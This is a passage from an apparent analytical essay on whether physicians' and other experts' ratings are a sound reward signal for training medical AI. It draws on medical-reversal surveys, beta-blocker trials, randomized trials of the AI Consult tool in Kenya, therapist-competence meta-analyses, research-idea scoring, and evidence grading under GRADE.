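Vinay Prasad, a physician, and two colleagues made a first estimate of how common reversals are by reading every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2009. The Incidental Economist's *How much of what doctors do is wrong?* quotes their results at length. Of 124 articles about a medical practice, 72% were about a new one, which leaves about 35 on practices already in use. Sixteen of those reversed the practice and about as many confirmed it. In 13 of the 16 reversals, one reason for the original practice was confidence that it made physiological sense, as it was for suppressing extra heartbeats before CAST.

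Prasad and a larger team then covered ten years of the same journal in *A decade of reversal* (2013). Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 reversed it, 138 reaffirmed it, and 79 were inconclusive.

Herrera-Perez and colleagues, again including Prasad, counted only randomized trials, starting with 3,017 articles from three journals. They removed 1,373 because the practice was new and another 1,229 because the result was favorable or inconclusive, which left 415 possible reversals. For each one, they looked for a systematic review, which combines the evidence from many studies of one question. They dropped 19 trials that a review contradicted, leaving 396.

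| Survey | Studies of any medical practice | Studies of established practice | Reversals | Share of all studies | Share of studies of established practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One journal, 2009 | 124 | about 35 | 16 | 13% | about 46% |
| One journal, 2001–2010 | 1,344 | 363 | 146 | 11% | 40% |
| Three journals, 2003–2017 | 3,017 | 1,644 | 396 | 13% | 24% |

The low and high percentages are based on the same reversals but different totals. The total for the low percentages includes trials of new treatments, which can't reverse an established practice. Nearly half of the trials in the largest survey were of new treatments, and excluding them raises the reversal rate from 13% to 24%. The higher figure is more useful to a developer because physicians' approval mostly concerns treatments already in use.

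The difference between the 40% rate in one survey and the 24% rate in another is harder to explain. Including the 19 contradicted cases would have raised the 24% only to 25%. The journals differ, and so may the researchers' judgments about which practices were established and which results were inconclusive. The second and third surveys don't overlap, because the third skipped the years of the *New England Journal* that the second had covered. Together they found 542 reversals in 2,007 tests of established practice, or 27%.

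### Why this isn't the error rate of medicine

People have often misread these figures. Retraction Watch's *So how often does medical consensus turn out to be wrong?* (2011) at first multiplied the 13% by the four years of medical school to get 52%, which seemed to confirm an old saying that half of what medical students learn will prove wrong or out of date within five years. The site published a correction after a reader pointed out that the number of studies also grows fourfold, so the share stays at 13%. Advisory Board (2013) wrote that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective, but the 40% applied only to practices that someone had chosen to test and whose results one journal had chosen to publish.

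Researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt. Another reader of Retraction Watch remarked that no leading journal would run a debate on whether the heart circulates blood. Prasad told the site that the surveys could overestimate or underestimate how often established practices are wrong. A prestigious journal attracts large trials with surprising results, which raises the rate of reversals. But researchers test only a fraction of current practices at any one time, so many mistakes may go undiscovered.

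We can learn little from the surveys about medicine as a whole. Suppose a specialty has 1,000 established practices, and trials have tested 100 of them and reversed 24. If 2% of the 900 untested practices are also no better than doing less, the total is 42, or 4.2% of the specialty. If 40% are, the total is 384, or 38.4%. The reversal rate among tested practices is 24% in both cases.

Much of medical practice is untested. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, cite an analysis of reviews by Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical research, in which the evidence could neither support nor refute 49% of treatments. They also cite a finding that 48% of the American College of Cardiology's recommendations were based only on expert opinion. A practice that hasn't been tested in trials may still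 work, but a developer has only physicians' opinions to judge it by.

The surveys also leave out cases where doctors wrongly neglect a helpful treatment, because a reversal by definition concerns something doctors do unnecessarily. In *A decade of reversal*, 756 of the 981 articles on new practices found the new practice better than current care. Physicians can't fairly be blamed for not recommending treatments that nobody had tested, but a reward model trained on their earlier judgments would still favor the older, less effective treatments.

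### Reversals that are open to doubt

A single trial can be wrong. A commenter on Retraction Watch raised this objection to the 2009 survey, adding that the consensus may rest on many earlier trials. One of the survey's authors replied that in all 16 cases the consensus rested on much more limited data, and that the new trial was typically larger, often larger than all its predecessors combined, or had better controls. This reply is a good answer for those 16 cases, but the later lists are longer and more mixed.

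Herrera-Perez and colleagues found that systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals they identified (53%). For 109 the reviews were inconclusive, and for 78 there was no review. If only confirmed reversals count, the reversal rate among tests of established practice falls from 24% to about 13%. This standard is probably too strict, because a lack of later research doesn't make a trial wrong.

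The list also includes practices that were never close to a consensus. A practice counted as established if it appeared in guidelines or was demonstrably used outside trials, even if not widely. Wearable activity trackers for weight loss are on the list, for example. Physicians might never have rated such a practice highly, so 396 overstates the number of times a consensus failed.

Some of the trials were also too small to rule out a useful benefit. Herrera-Perez and colleagues classed a trial as negative if it didn't show that the established practice was better, and a small trial can easily fail to show a real effect. One of the reversals they list comes from a trial that compared 16 people taking the sleeping pill zopiclone with 12 taking a placebo.

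Even a large trial may not settle whether a practice works. A trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties enrolled 160,921 women and found 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer in the screened group. Plausible effects ranged from 34% fewer deaths to 4% more, so the benefit was statistically uncertain. The survey counts this as a reversal, but a reader could reasonably call it inconclusive.

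A trial's findings can also be correct for its own patients but mislead doctors about others, as CAST's did. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, call the findings "indisputable" but argue that cardiologists extended them too far. Nearly four in five of CAST's patients had entered within 30 days of a heart attack, and over a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow to the heart. For decades afterward, doctors avoided flecainide in people with quite different heart problems.

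Later studies suggest that some people with coronary disease might safely take flecainide. In one that Karakasis and colleagues review, 9.1% of patients with stable coronary disease who took flecainide for atrial fibrillation died within three years, compared with 19.3% of similar patients on other rhythm drugs. In another, patients with obstructed arteries did worse on drugs in flecainide's class. Doctors chose who got which drug in both studies, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't correct for. Karakasis and colleagues therefore see the newer evidence as a reason to run more trials, not to change practice.

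The dispute over coronary stents has been more heated. In 2007 a trial called COURAGE found that people with stable chest pain who routinely received stents did no better than those who started on drugs alone. Defenders of stenting objected that the trial was too small, its patients were unrepresentative, and many had switched treatments. A 2012 trial, FAME 2, then found that stenting guided by a pressure measurement led to fewer later procedures, but not to fewer deaths, heart attacks or strokes. Prasad and Ioannidis reply that COURAGE had shown nearly the same thing, since doctors had to place about 12 stents to avoid one later procedure in COURAGE and about 10 in FAME 2. They propose that evidence for reviving a practice should use outcomes and comparisons at least as rigorous as those in the trial that overturned it.

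### What the reward would have favored

Guidelines had supported several of the reversed practices, so it is fairly easy to work out what a rubric would have contained just before the trial. National stroke guidelines, for example, recommended tight compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. In June 2009 a trial of about 2,500 stroke patients found clots in 10.0% of those who wore thigh-length stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't. Adverse events occurred in 5% of patients with stockings and 1% of those without.

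Suppose that a month earlier a developer had asked stroke physicians for a rubric on preventing clots. It might award 5 points for explaining the risk, 5 for recommending stockings and 4 for telling the patient to consult the stroke team. An answer that did all three would score 14/14, or 1.00, and an otherwise identical answer without the stockings would score 9/14, or 0.64. In a group of these two answers, the average is 0.82, so each update would make the advice to wear stockings more likely. The policy would learn to recommend stockings, which caused about four extra adverse events per 100 patients and did not measurably reduce clots.

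The same would have happened with other entries in the survey by Herrera-Perez and colleagues. American and British obstetric colleges supported immediate delivery for women whose waters broke prematurely at 34 weeks or later. The trial found that immediate delivery did not significantly reduce infections among the newborns, and more of them had trouble breathing. The amount of harm would have varied a great deal, however. Rewarding a model for recommending encainide could have killed people, whereas rewarding it for recommending padded hip protectors would have wasted money and caused some discomfort, because elderly people who were prescribed the pads broke about as many hips as those who weren't.

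Doctors can continue a practice for years after a trial contradicts it. According to Prasad and Ioannidis, stenting fell by 13% in the month after COURAGE but was back to its earlier level by 2010. Prasad guessed that the medical community takes about a decade to accept a reversal, but he based this mainly on one example that Ioannidis had studied, which is thin evidence for a general figure. Still, a developer who collected new ratings a year or two after a reversal could easily get the old answer again.

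### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

A developer writing a rubric about heart attacks now would face a reversal that may be only partly complete. Beta-blockers, which slow the heart, have been a standard treatment after heart attacks for decades. Maloney contrasted them with encainide and flecainide in 1989 because studies had shown that beta-blockers did improve survival. But those studies predate statins and the routine reopening of blocked arteries, as Borja Ibáñez, who presented one of the new trials, points out in the American College of Cardiology's *Beta-Blocker Therapy Following MI the Focus of Late-Breaking Research* (2025). Beta-blockers may therefore add little to modern care.

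The answer seems to depend on the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Doctors agree that beta-blockers help when it is low. The recent trials enrolled people in whom it was 40% or higher:

| Trial | Ejection fraction | Result with beta-blockers |
|---|---|---|
| REDUCE-AMI, April 2024 | normal | no fewer deaths or new heart attacks |
| REBOOT, August 2025 | above 40% | no fewer deaths, new heart attacks or admissions for heart failure |
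| BETAMI-DANBLOCK, August 2025 | 40% or higher | fewer deaths and major cardiovascular events, 14.2% against 16.3% |
| Five trials pooled, November 2025 | 50% or higher | no fewer deaths, heart attacks or cases of heart failure |

The first result comes from the American College of Cardiology's *Randomized Evaluation of Decreased Usage of Beta-Blockers After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (2024). The next two trials were presented in the same conference session, and their results conflicted. Both were large. REBOOT had 8,505 patients, according to Hospital Healthcare Europe, and BETAMI-DANBLOCK had 5,574, according to Chapman (2025), in *Conflicting data support selective approach to beta-blocker use post-MI*. In BETAMI-DANBLOCK, beta-blockers prevented a death or major event in about one person in 48 over three and a half years, an effect small enough for one large trial to detect and another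 to miss. The two trials also counted different events, which makes them harder to compare.

Pooling the data resolved part of the conflict. The American College of Cardiology's *Beta-Blockers Failed to Reduce Death, MI or HF* (2025) describes an analysis of 17,801 patients from five trials, including those with a normal ejection fraction from REBOOT and BETAMI-DANBLOCK. Beta-blockers made no clear difference to these patients over a median of 3.6 years. The European Society of Cardiology (2025) reports that the combined data suggest a possible benefit for people with an ejection fraction between 40% and 49%. *Effect of beta blockers in acute and chronic coronary syndromes* (January 2026) noted that guidelines still recommended the drugs regardless of ejection fraction.

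A rubric based on those guidelines would award points for recommending a beta-blocker to every patient. That recommendation is well supported for a patient with an ejection fraction of 30%, plausible at 45% and probably wrong at 60%, so the criterion should at least depend on ejection fraction. Updating the rubric after each new trial would also have been risky. A developer who did so would have removed the points for patients with normal ejection fractions in April 2024, then had to choose between two opposite results released on the same afternoon in August 2025. The pooled analysis, which gave a clearer answer for those patients, came 19 months after the first trial.

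## Do decisions and ideas that experts rate higher lead to better results?

Physicians have been wrong about particular practices, such as suppressing extra heartbeats, but their ratings could still be a good guide to most of the advice a reward model scores. To find out, researchers have to collect ratings of many decisions and then track the results. They have done this for an AI tool in Kenyan clinics, for psychotherapists and for research ideas.

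### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma, instead of a physician. In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult, a tool that uses the language model GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. Whenever the officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the tool shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they don't have to follow its advice.

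Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics. They randomly assigned half of the officers in each clinic to get the tool. Then 108 physicians, who didn't know that the study involved an AI tool, reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They rated each visit from 1 to 5 on four aspects of care, and a 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

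After a month to get used to the tool, officers who had it made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The last figure amounts to one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis, but the blind ratings offer some protection against bias.

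Patients reported no clear benefit. Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, and 3.8% of those who had seen an officer with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23), and Penda reached fewer than 40% of the patients.

The physicians rated the record of each visit and never saw the patient. AI Consult reads the same record and prompts officers to fill it in. By the end of the study, officers with the tool typically wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. A physician who reads a fuller note may find fewer errors even if the patient got the same care. Errors fell most in history-taking, where the rating depends most on what the officer wrote down.

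The researchers also had GPT-4.1 grade the visits. It was similar to the model that had advised the officers, and its grades showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors, a larger improvement than the physicians' grades showed. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people work toward it.

### A randomized trial with better follow-up

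In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested the same tool from April to July 2025, with treatment failure as the main outcome. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit and lost touch with 90 of them.

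Six Kenyan family physicians rated the records of 2,000 visits without knowing which officers had AI Consult. With the tool, the adjusted odds of a higher rating were 71% greater for the appropriateness of the treatment plan, 74% greater for the diagnosis and 68% greater for the completeness of the notes.

The patients' results were much less clear:

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
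| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

Before adjustment, the odds of treatment failure were about 8% higher with the tool. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, they were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with anything from a large benefit to slight harm.

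The raw and adjusted figures probably point in opposite directions because the two groups of patients came from different clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 of the 353 patients saw an officer with the tool, while at Pipeline only 90 of 675 did. The study assigned officers to the two groups at random, and some saw far more patients than others. If the tool happened to be used more at clinics where treatment often fails anyway, the raw comparison would make the tool look bad.

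Suppose there are just two clinics, and the tool prevents a quarter of the failures at both:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The tool helps at each clinic but seems to do harm overall, because three quarters of its patients came from the clinic with sicker people. Adjustment largely removes this problem by comparing patients within the same clinic. In the real trial, the estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average. The adjusted figure is fairer, but it doesn't establish a benefit.

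The outcome also depended partly on expert opinion. Treatment failure could mean that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Two of the six panel members reviewed each reported event and decided whether it counted as a failure. If a plan the panel disliked led to a reported problem, the panel could therefore mark it down in both the rating and the outcome, which should have made the two agree more. Hospital admissions and deaths depend less on anyone's judgment, but there were only 31.

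### Why the patients didn't clearly benefit

The physicians may have given credit for things that don't help patients. Some of the trial's other results fit this explanation. Among patients with a fever, 76% of those seen with the tool got antibiotics, compared with 79% of those seen without it. The panel judged the antibiotic decision correct in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without it. If treatment plans had improved, these decisions might have improved too. But these figures cover only 315 patients, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed.

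A study at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria gives stronger evidence. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers write a care plan, receive feedback from a language model and then revise the plan if they wished, so the researchers could compare two plans for the same patient. They also had physicians at the clinics write independent plans, and tested patients for malaria, anemia and urinary tract infections.

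The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Abaluck and colleagues report that academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians at the clinics saw little or no improvement. With the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative but more anemia and urinary infection tests that did, and they didn't detect significantly more cases. So the experts' judgment depended on whether they worked from the notes or at the clinic. A reward model that scores only text has the same limitation as the academic physicians, because it also relies on the written record.

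AI Consult may instead have helped, but too little for the trial to detect. The figures from the 2025 study imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits conducted without the tool. In the trial, only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure. Most of the errors therefore caused no recorded failure within two weeks.

Suppose, generously, that treatment errors cause all the failures and that the errors the tool prevents are as dangerous as the rest. If the tool prevents 13% of errors, failures should also fall by 13%, from 2.0% to about 1.75%. But Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. A 13% reduction corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.87, which is well inside the interval of 0.55 to 1.08. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether the physicians' ratings track harm closely or not at all, though the result makes it unlikely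 that the tool halves treatment failures.

In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, the panel considered 92% of the outputs mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 19.5% of them. Advice can't help a patient if nobody acts on it, so the trial may understate how good the advice was.

The outcome measure may also have been too coarse to detect a benefit. Many primary care patients have illnesses that go away on their own. Alastair Denniston, who co-authored the trial, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may therefore change results very little. Fourteen days is also too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure, which prevents strokes years later, or of avoiding an unnecessary antibiotic, which mainly helps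 other people by slowing resistance.

An outcome measure can look better when care is worse. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate drugs went on to seek care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think the patients given inappropriate drugs may have been satisfied because they got the medicine they wanted. A developer who treated outside visits as a sign of failure would reward unnecessary prescriptions. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a related difficulty in choosing what to measure: outcomes that researchers can easily trace to a language model tend to matter less to patients than outcomes such as death, which have many other causes.

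A small benefit seems the most likely explanation, because on the arithmetic we would expect an unclear result even if the ratings were valid. The Nigerian study gives good reason to suspect that fuller notes explain part of the higher ratings. A developer could reasonably use such ratings to look for gross errors, but would be wrong to assume that a 13% reduction in rated errors means 13% less harm.

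### Therapists whom observers rate as skilled

Research on psychotherapy avoids the problem with notes, because observers can listen to recordings of the sessions. They usually rate adherence, which is how closely the therapist follows the chosen method, and competence, which is how skillfully the therapist applies it. Some training courses require good ratings on both before a therapist can qualify, so these ratings are a fair example of what the profession approves of.

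*Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) pooled 36 studies that compared ratings of therapists' adherence and competence with patients' improvement. The correlation with improvement was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither was statistically significant.

A reward model has to choose between alternatives, so it helps to turn these correlations into choices. Take two patients at random. If ratings and improvement both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the chance that the patient with the higher-rated therapist improved more is

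1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of 0.07 gives 52%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Later reviews found somewhat stronger relationships, especially for competence. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 62 studies and summarized the earlier reviews. These include a 2014 review of cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches patients to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, and a review on children and adolescents, *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019).

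| Therapies reviewed | What observers rated | Correlation with improvement | Chance that the higher-rated therapist's patient improved more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 2010 | adherence | 0.02 | 51% |
| Adult, 2010 | competence | 0.07 | 52% |
| Cognitive behavioral, 2014 | competence | 0.24 | 58% |
| Child and adolescent, 2019 | adherence | 0.10 | 53% |
| Adult, 2022 | adherence | 0.06 | 52% |
| Adult, 2022 | competence | 0.17 | 55% |
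| Adult, 2022, allowing for differences between therapists | competence | 0.03 | 51% |

The 2014 review found the strongest correlation for competence, 0.38 for depression, based on only seven studies. At that correlation, the higher-rated of two cases has a 62% chance of having the better outcome. A reward model that picked the better option that often would be useful, but far less reliable than most people would expect from expert ratings.

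Many of the studies didn't allow for the fact that some therapists get better results than others in general, perhaps because they are warm and easy to trust. If observers also tend to see warm therapists as competent, competence will appear to help even if the techniques themselves do nothing. Power and colleagues therefore separately pooled seven studies that had allowed for such differences, and the correlation dropped to 0.03 (last row of the table). Those studies had only 517 patients, and the confidence interval of −0.15 to 0.21 includes 0.17, so we can't conclude that the relationship disappears.

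The studies may also understate how much competence matters, because the therapists in them were unusually alike. Many took part in clinical trials, which train and supervise therapists closely to keep the treatment consistent. If the standard deviation of competence is k times as large in ordinary practice as in the studies, the usual correction for this turns an observed correlation r into

k × r / √(1 + r² × (k² − 1))

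With k = 2, a correlation of 0.17 becomes 0.33, and the chance of picking the better therapist rises from 55% to 61%. Nobody knows the true value of k, so this only illustrates how large the effect could be.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because most observers rated sessions with real patients, and a cooperative patient who is already improving can make a therapist look skilled. Bergvall, Linde and colleagues avoided this in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (2024) by rating competence in role-plays, where every therapist treated the same kind of simulated patient. The study included 29 therapists and 85 patients at two clinics in Stockholm, according to Physician's Weekly. The researchers found no evidence that developing the therapists' competence would affect patients' results, according to ConsultantLive's *Study finds no link between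 therapist CBT skill and patient outcomes*. With so few therapists, they could have missed a modest effect.

Ratings may be more useful at the extremes. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites a study by Branson and colleagues in which patients' results didn't improve steadily with the therapist's competence, but the highest-rated 10% of therapists had the best results and the lowest-rated 10% had the worst. If this holds more widely, a reward model could use experts' ratings to steer away from very poor therapy, but small differences in ratings between ordinary answers would be a poor guide to which works better.

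Some evidence is more encouraging. *Does technique matter?* (2024), a meta-analysis of 13 studies, reports a correlation of 0.19 between how much therapists used therapeutic techniques and how well patients did, though a therapist can use a technique often without using it well. Power and colleagues also found correlations of 0.15 and 0.23 for "integrity", which combines adherence and competence with keeping the treatment distinct from other methods. These figures come from only four and three samples, respectively, and researchers define integrity in different ways.

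Webb and colleagues suggest that therapists' adherence and competence may have little effect on whether patients get better, though they warn that results varied a lot between studies. If so, a therapy chatbot trained on experts' ratings could become very good at what therapists admire in one another but help its users hardly any more than before.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

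Reviewers who judge a research proposal have to guess whether it will work. The safety researchers who rated proposals for *TASTE* never found out, because nobody carried the proposals out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had another set of ideas carried out, all of them new ways of prompting language models.

They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea from the topics they preferred. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and then wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but they had to keep the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, scored the finished projects from 1 to 10. Other reviewers had already scored the ideas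 before anyone tried them:

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effectiveness, before the experiments | 4.83 | 6.00 |
| Effectiveness, after the experiments | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall, before the experiments | 4.60 | 5.38 |
| Overall, after the experiments | 3.97 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored over a point higher than the human ideas on expected effectiveness, a statistically significant difference. Afterward they scored about two thirds of a point lower, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27). Si and colleagues get a significant result if they treat all 181 reviews as independent, but that analysis is less convincing because the four or five reviewers of each project would all have seen the same disappointing experiment. The evidence is stronger that the AI ideas' scores fell further, by 1.88 points compared with 0.05 for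 the human ideas (p = 0.003).

The first reviewers had often assumed that the experiments would succeed. One wrote that an AI idea would make "a solid paper" if they did, but admitted that the method might not work at all. The later reviewers saw the results, and they also noticed problems that few had considered earlier, such as weak comparisons with existing methods and high computing requirements.

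Some AI ideas also called for more work than the researchers could do. One idea, which reviewers found exciting, was to have native speakers of several languages judge the model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the project for this. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six of the AI ideas. Excluding those six didn't change the main result, so the substitutions explain only a small part of the fall.

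Reviewers were also poor at ranking ideas from the same source. For effectiveness, the correlation between scores before and after the experiments was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. By the same formula as for therapists, the chance of picking which of two ideas later scored higher was 55% for AI ideas and 51% for human ones. These estimates are very rough because there were only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, and the true correlations could be moderately strong.

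The later scores are also expert opinions, so experts again partly decided the outcome, but these opinions were better informed because the reviewers could see whether the method had beaten its rivals. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the results are little guide to how good current models' ideas are, but what they show about the reviewers is still relevant. A reward model trained on the early scores would have learned to favor proposals like the AI agent's, which looked better as proposals but did no better when carried out. Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict the results of experiments instead.

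### How the three cases compare

In all three cases, experts gave their first ratings without knowing the results. They could see full notes, polished technique or an ambitious plan, which were easier to judge than their effects. In each study, it was also hard to find an outcome that was both meaningful and independent of expert opinion. The psychotherapy studies came closest by measuring patients' symptoms, although clinicians did some of the measuring.

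The evidence against the ratings is stronger in some cases than in others. In Kenya, the patients' results don't rule out that the ratings track harm well. In psychotherapy, dozens of studies suggest that the relationship between ratings and outcomes is weak for most treatments, though the therapists may not have varied enough to reveal a stronger one, which is the main doubt. For research ideas, reviewers rated one group of proposals higher, but that group lost its lead once researchers tried the proposals. This result comes from one small study in one field.

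The remedies also differ. Reviewers of research ideas became better informed when they saw the experiments, so a developer could collect ratings after the results are available. That would help less in primary care, where most patients recover whatever the officer does, so one patient's recovery is weak evidence about the advice. Psychotherapy researchers would first need to compare therapists who differ more in skill, preferably ones who treat similar patients.

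The Kenyan trial is also the closest of the three to what happens in training. The psychotherapy studies compared therapists who already differed, and Si and colleagues compared ideas from two sources. Agweyu and colleagues introduced something that raised experts' ratings and then checked whether patients did better. A developer would want to know whether raising the ratings improves outcomes before rewarding a policy for them. However, Agweyu and colleagues would have needed many more patients to detect a benefit as small as the ratings imply, and more than 100,000 to detect modest changes in hospital admissions and deaths.

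## Should stronger evidence outrank expert opinion in a reward?

A developer who distrusts experts' ratings can use existing research instead of waiting years for patients' results. Researchers have already run trials of many treatments, and guideline panels have graded much of that research. A reward could give more points to advice backed by strong evidence than to advice that rests on opinion. This would help only if people can rank evidence sensibly and the ranking is a better guide than physicians' judgment when the two conflict.

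### What an evidence hierarchy ranks

An evidence hierarchy ranks kinds of study by how well they protect against error. Most versions put systematic reviews of randomized trials at the top, then single randomized trials, then studies comparing patients whose own doctors chose their treatment, then reports on a series of patients. Expert opinion usually comes last, often together with reasoning from physiology. Kaul and Khurshid recount that the movement for evidence-based medicine took hold in the 1990s because too many medical decisions relied solely on individual experts' opinions.

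Randomized trials rank high because chance decides who gets the treatment. When doctors and patients decide, the people who get it often differ from the rest in ways that affect their health. In the 1980s and 1990s, for example, several large studies found much less heart disease among women who took hormones after menopause. The Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned 16,608 women to hormones or a placebo, and in 2002 reported about 29% more coronary heart disease in the hormone group. Women who chose hormones tended to be healthier and wealthier to begin with, but that may not explain the whole difference, because the women in the trial were also older when they started.

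A high rank makes a finding more trustworthy, whether it supports a treatment or counts against it. This matters when a developer turns ranks into reward points, because the best-ranked evidence on a drug may show that the drug is useless or harmful.

### How GRADE rates certainty

Most guideline panels now use a more flexible system than a fixed ranking of study types. The best known is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues set out in the *BMJ* in 2008. Reviewers using GRADE rate the certainty of all the evidence on an outcome together, as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomized trials start at high and other studies start at low.

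Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies had serious flaws, if their results conflict, if they included too few people or events, or if unfavorable studies seem to have gone unpublished. They also lower it for indirectness, meaning the patients, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from the ones in question. They can raise the rating of nonrandomized studies if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

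Suppose reviewers had applied GRADE in 1988 to the drugs that cardiologists gave heart attack survivors to suppress extra heartbeats. Trials had shown that the drugs suppressed the beats, so the rating starts at high. But the question is whether they prevent deaths, and fewer extra beats are only indirect evidence of that. Reviewers could lower the rating by two levels for this, to low, and by another for the small number of deaths in the trials, to very low. If they had asked only whether the drugs suppress extra beats, the rating could have stayed at high. (It is easier to be this strict when one knows what the CAST trial found a year later.)

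GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. A panel makes a strong recommendation if it thinks nearly all patients should get the treatment, and a weak one if the choice depends on the patient. It weighs certainty along with the balance of benefits and harms, what patients value, and cost. In 2006 a World Health Organization panel strongly recommended the antiviral drug oseltamivir for people with H5N1 bird flu, even though the evidence was of very low certainty. It did so because the disease had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it and the drug was fairly safe. A developer who rewards strong recommendations may therefore not be rewarding strong evidence.

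### Is the ranking justified?

Weighting a reward by evidence grade makes sense if randomized trials are more trustworthy than other studies, if their results apply to the person asking, if a general grading scheme can capture the quality of particular evidence, and if expert opinion belongs on the same scale. Philosophers and physicians have challenged all of these claims.

In *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (2002), the philosopher John Worrall disputes that randomization makes two groups alike. In any one trial, chance may put more of the older or sicker patients in one group, and the number of characteristics that could matter is unlimited. With 20 unrelated characteristics, the chance that at least one differs significantly between the groups at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Worrall accepts that randomization stops doctors from steering healthier patients toward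 a new treatment, but thinks other precautions can do this too.

The statistician Stephen Senn answers the point about balance in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials* (2013). He argues that the groups don't need to match on every characteristic, because only the combined effect of their differences on the result matters, and the confidence interval already allows for the combined effect that chance is likely to produce. A trial with badly unlucky groups will still sometimes mislead, but statisticians can calculate how often.

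Worrall's case is stronger when a treatment's effect is very large. His main example is ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborns whose lungs are failing. About 80% of these babies had died under earlier treatment, and about 80% survived with ECMO. American researchers still ran two small randomized trials, in which five babies assigned to the earlier treatment died. In a British trial that followed in 1996, 30 of the 93 babies assigned to ECMO died, compared with 54 of the other 92.

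The early evidence had thus correctly shown that ECMO saved lives. GRADE partly allows for this, because reviewers can raise a rating by one level when the relative risk is below 0.5. A fall in deaths from 80% to 20% is a relative risk of 0.25, which would take the early evidence from low to moderate. The British trial found a smaller benefit, with 32% of babies dying with ECMO and 59% without it. The studies treated different kinds of babies, but the difference in results is still a reason not to rely on historical comparisons for treatments with modest effects.

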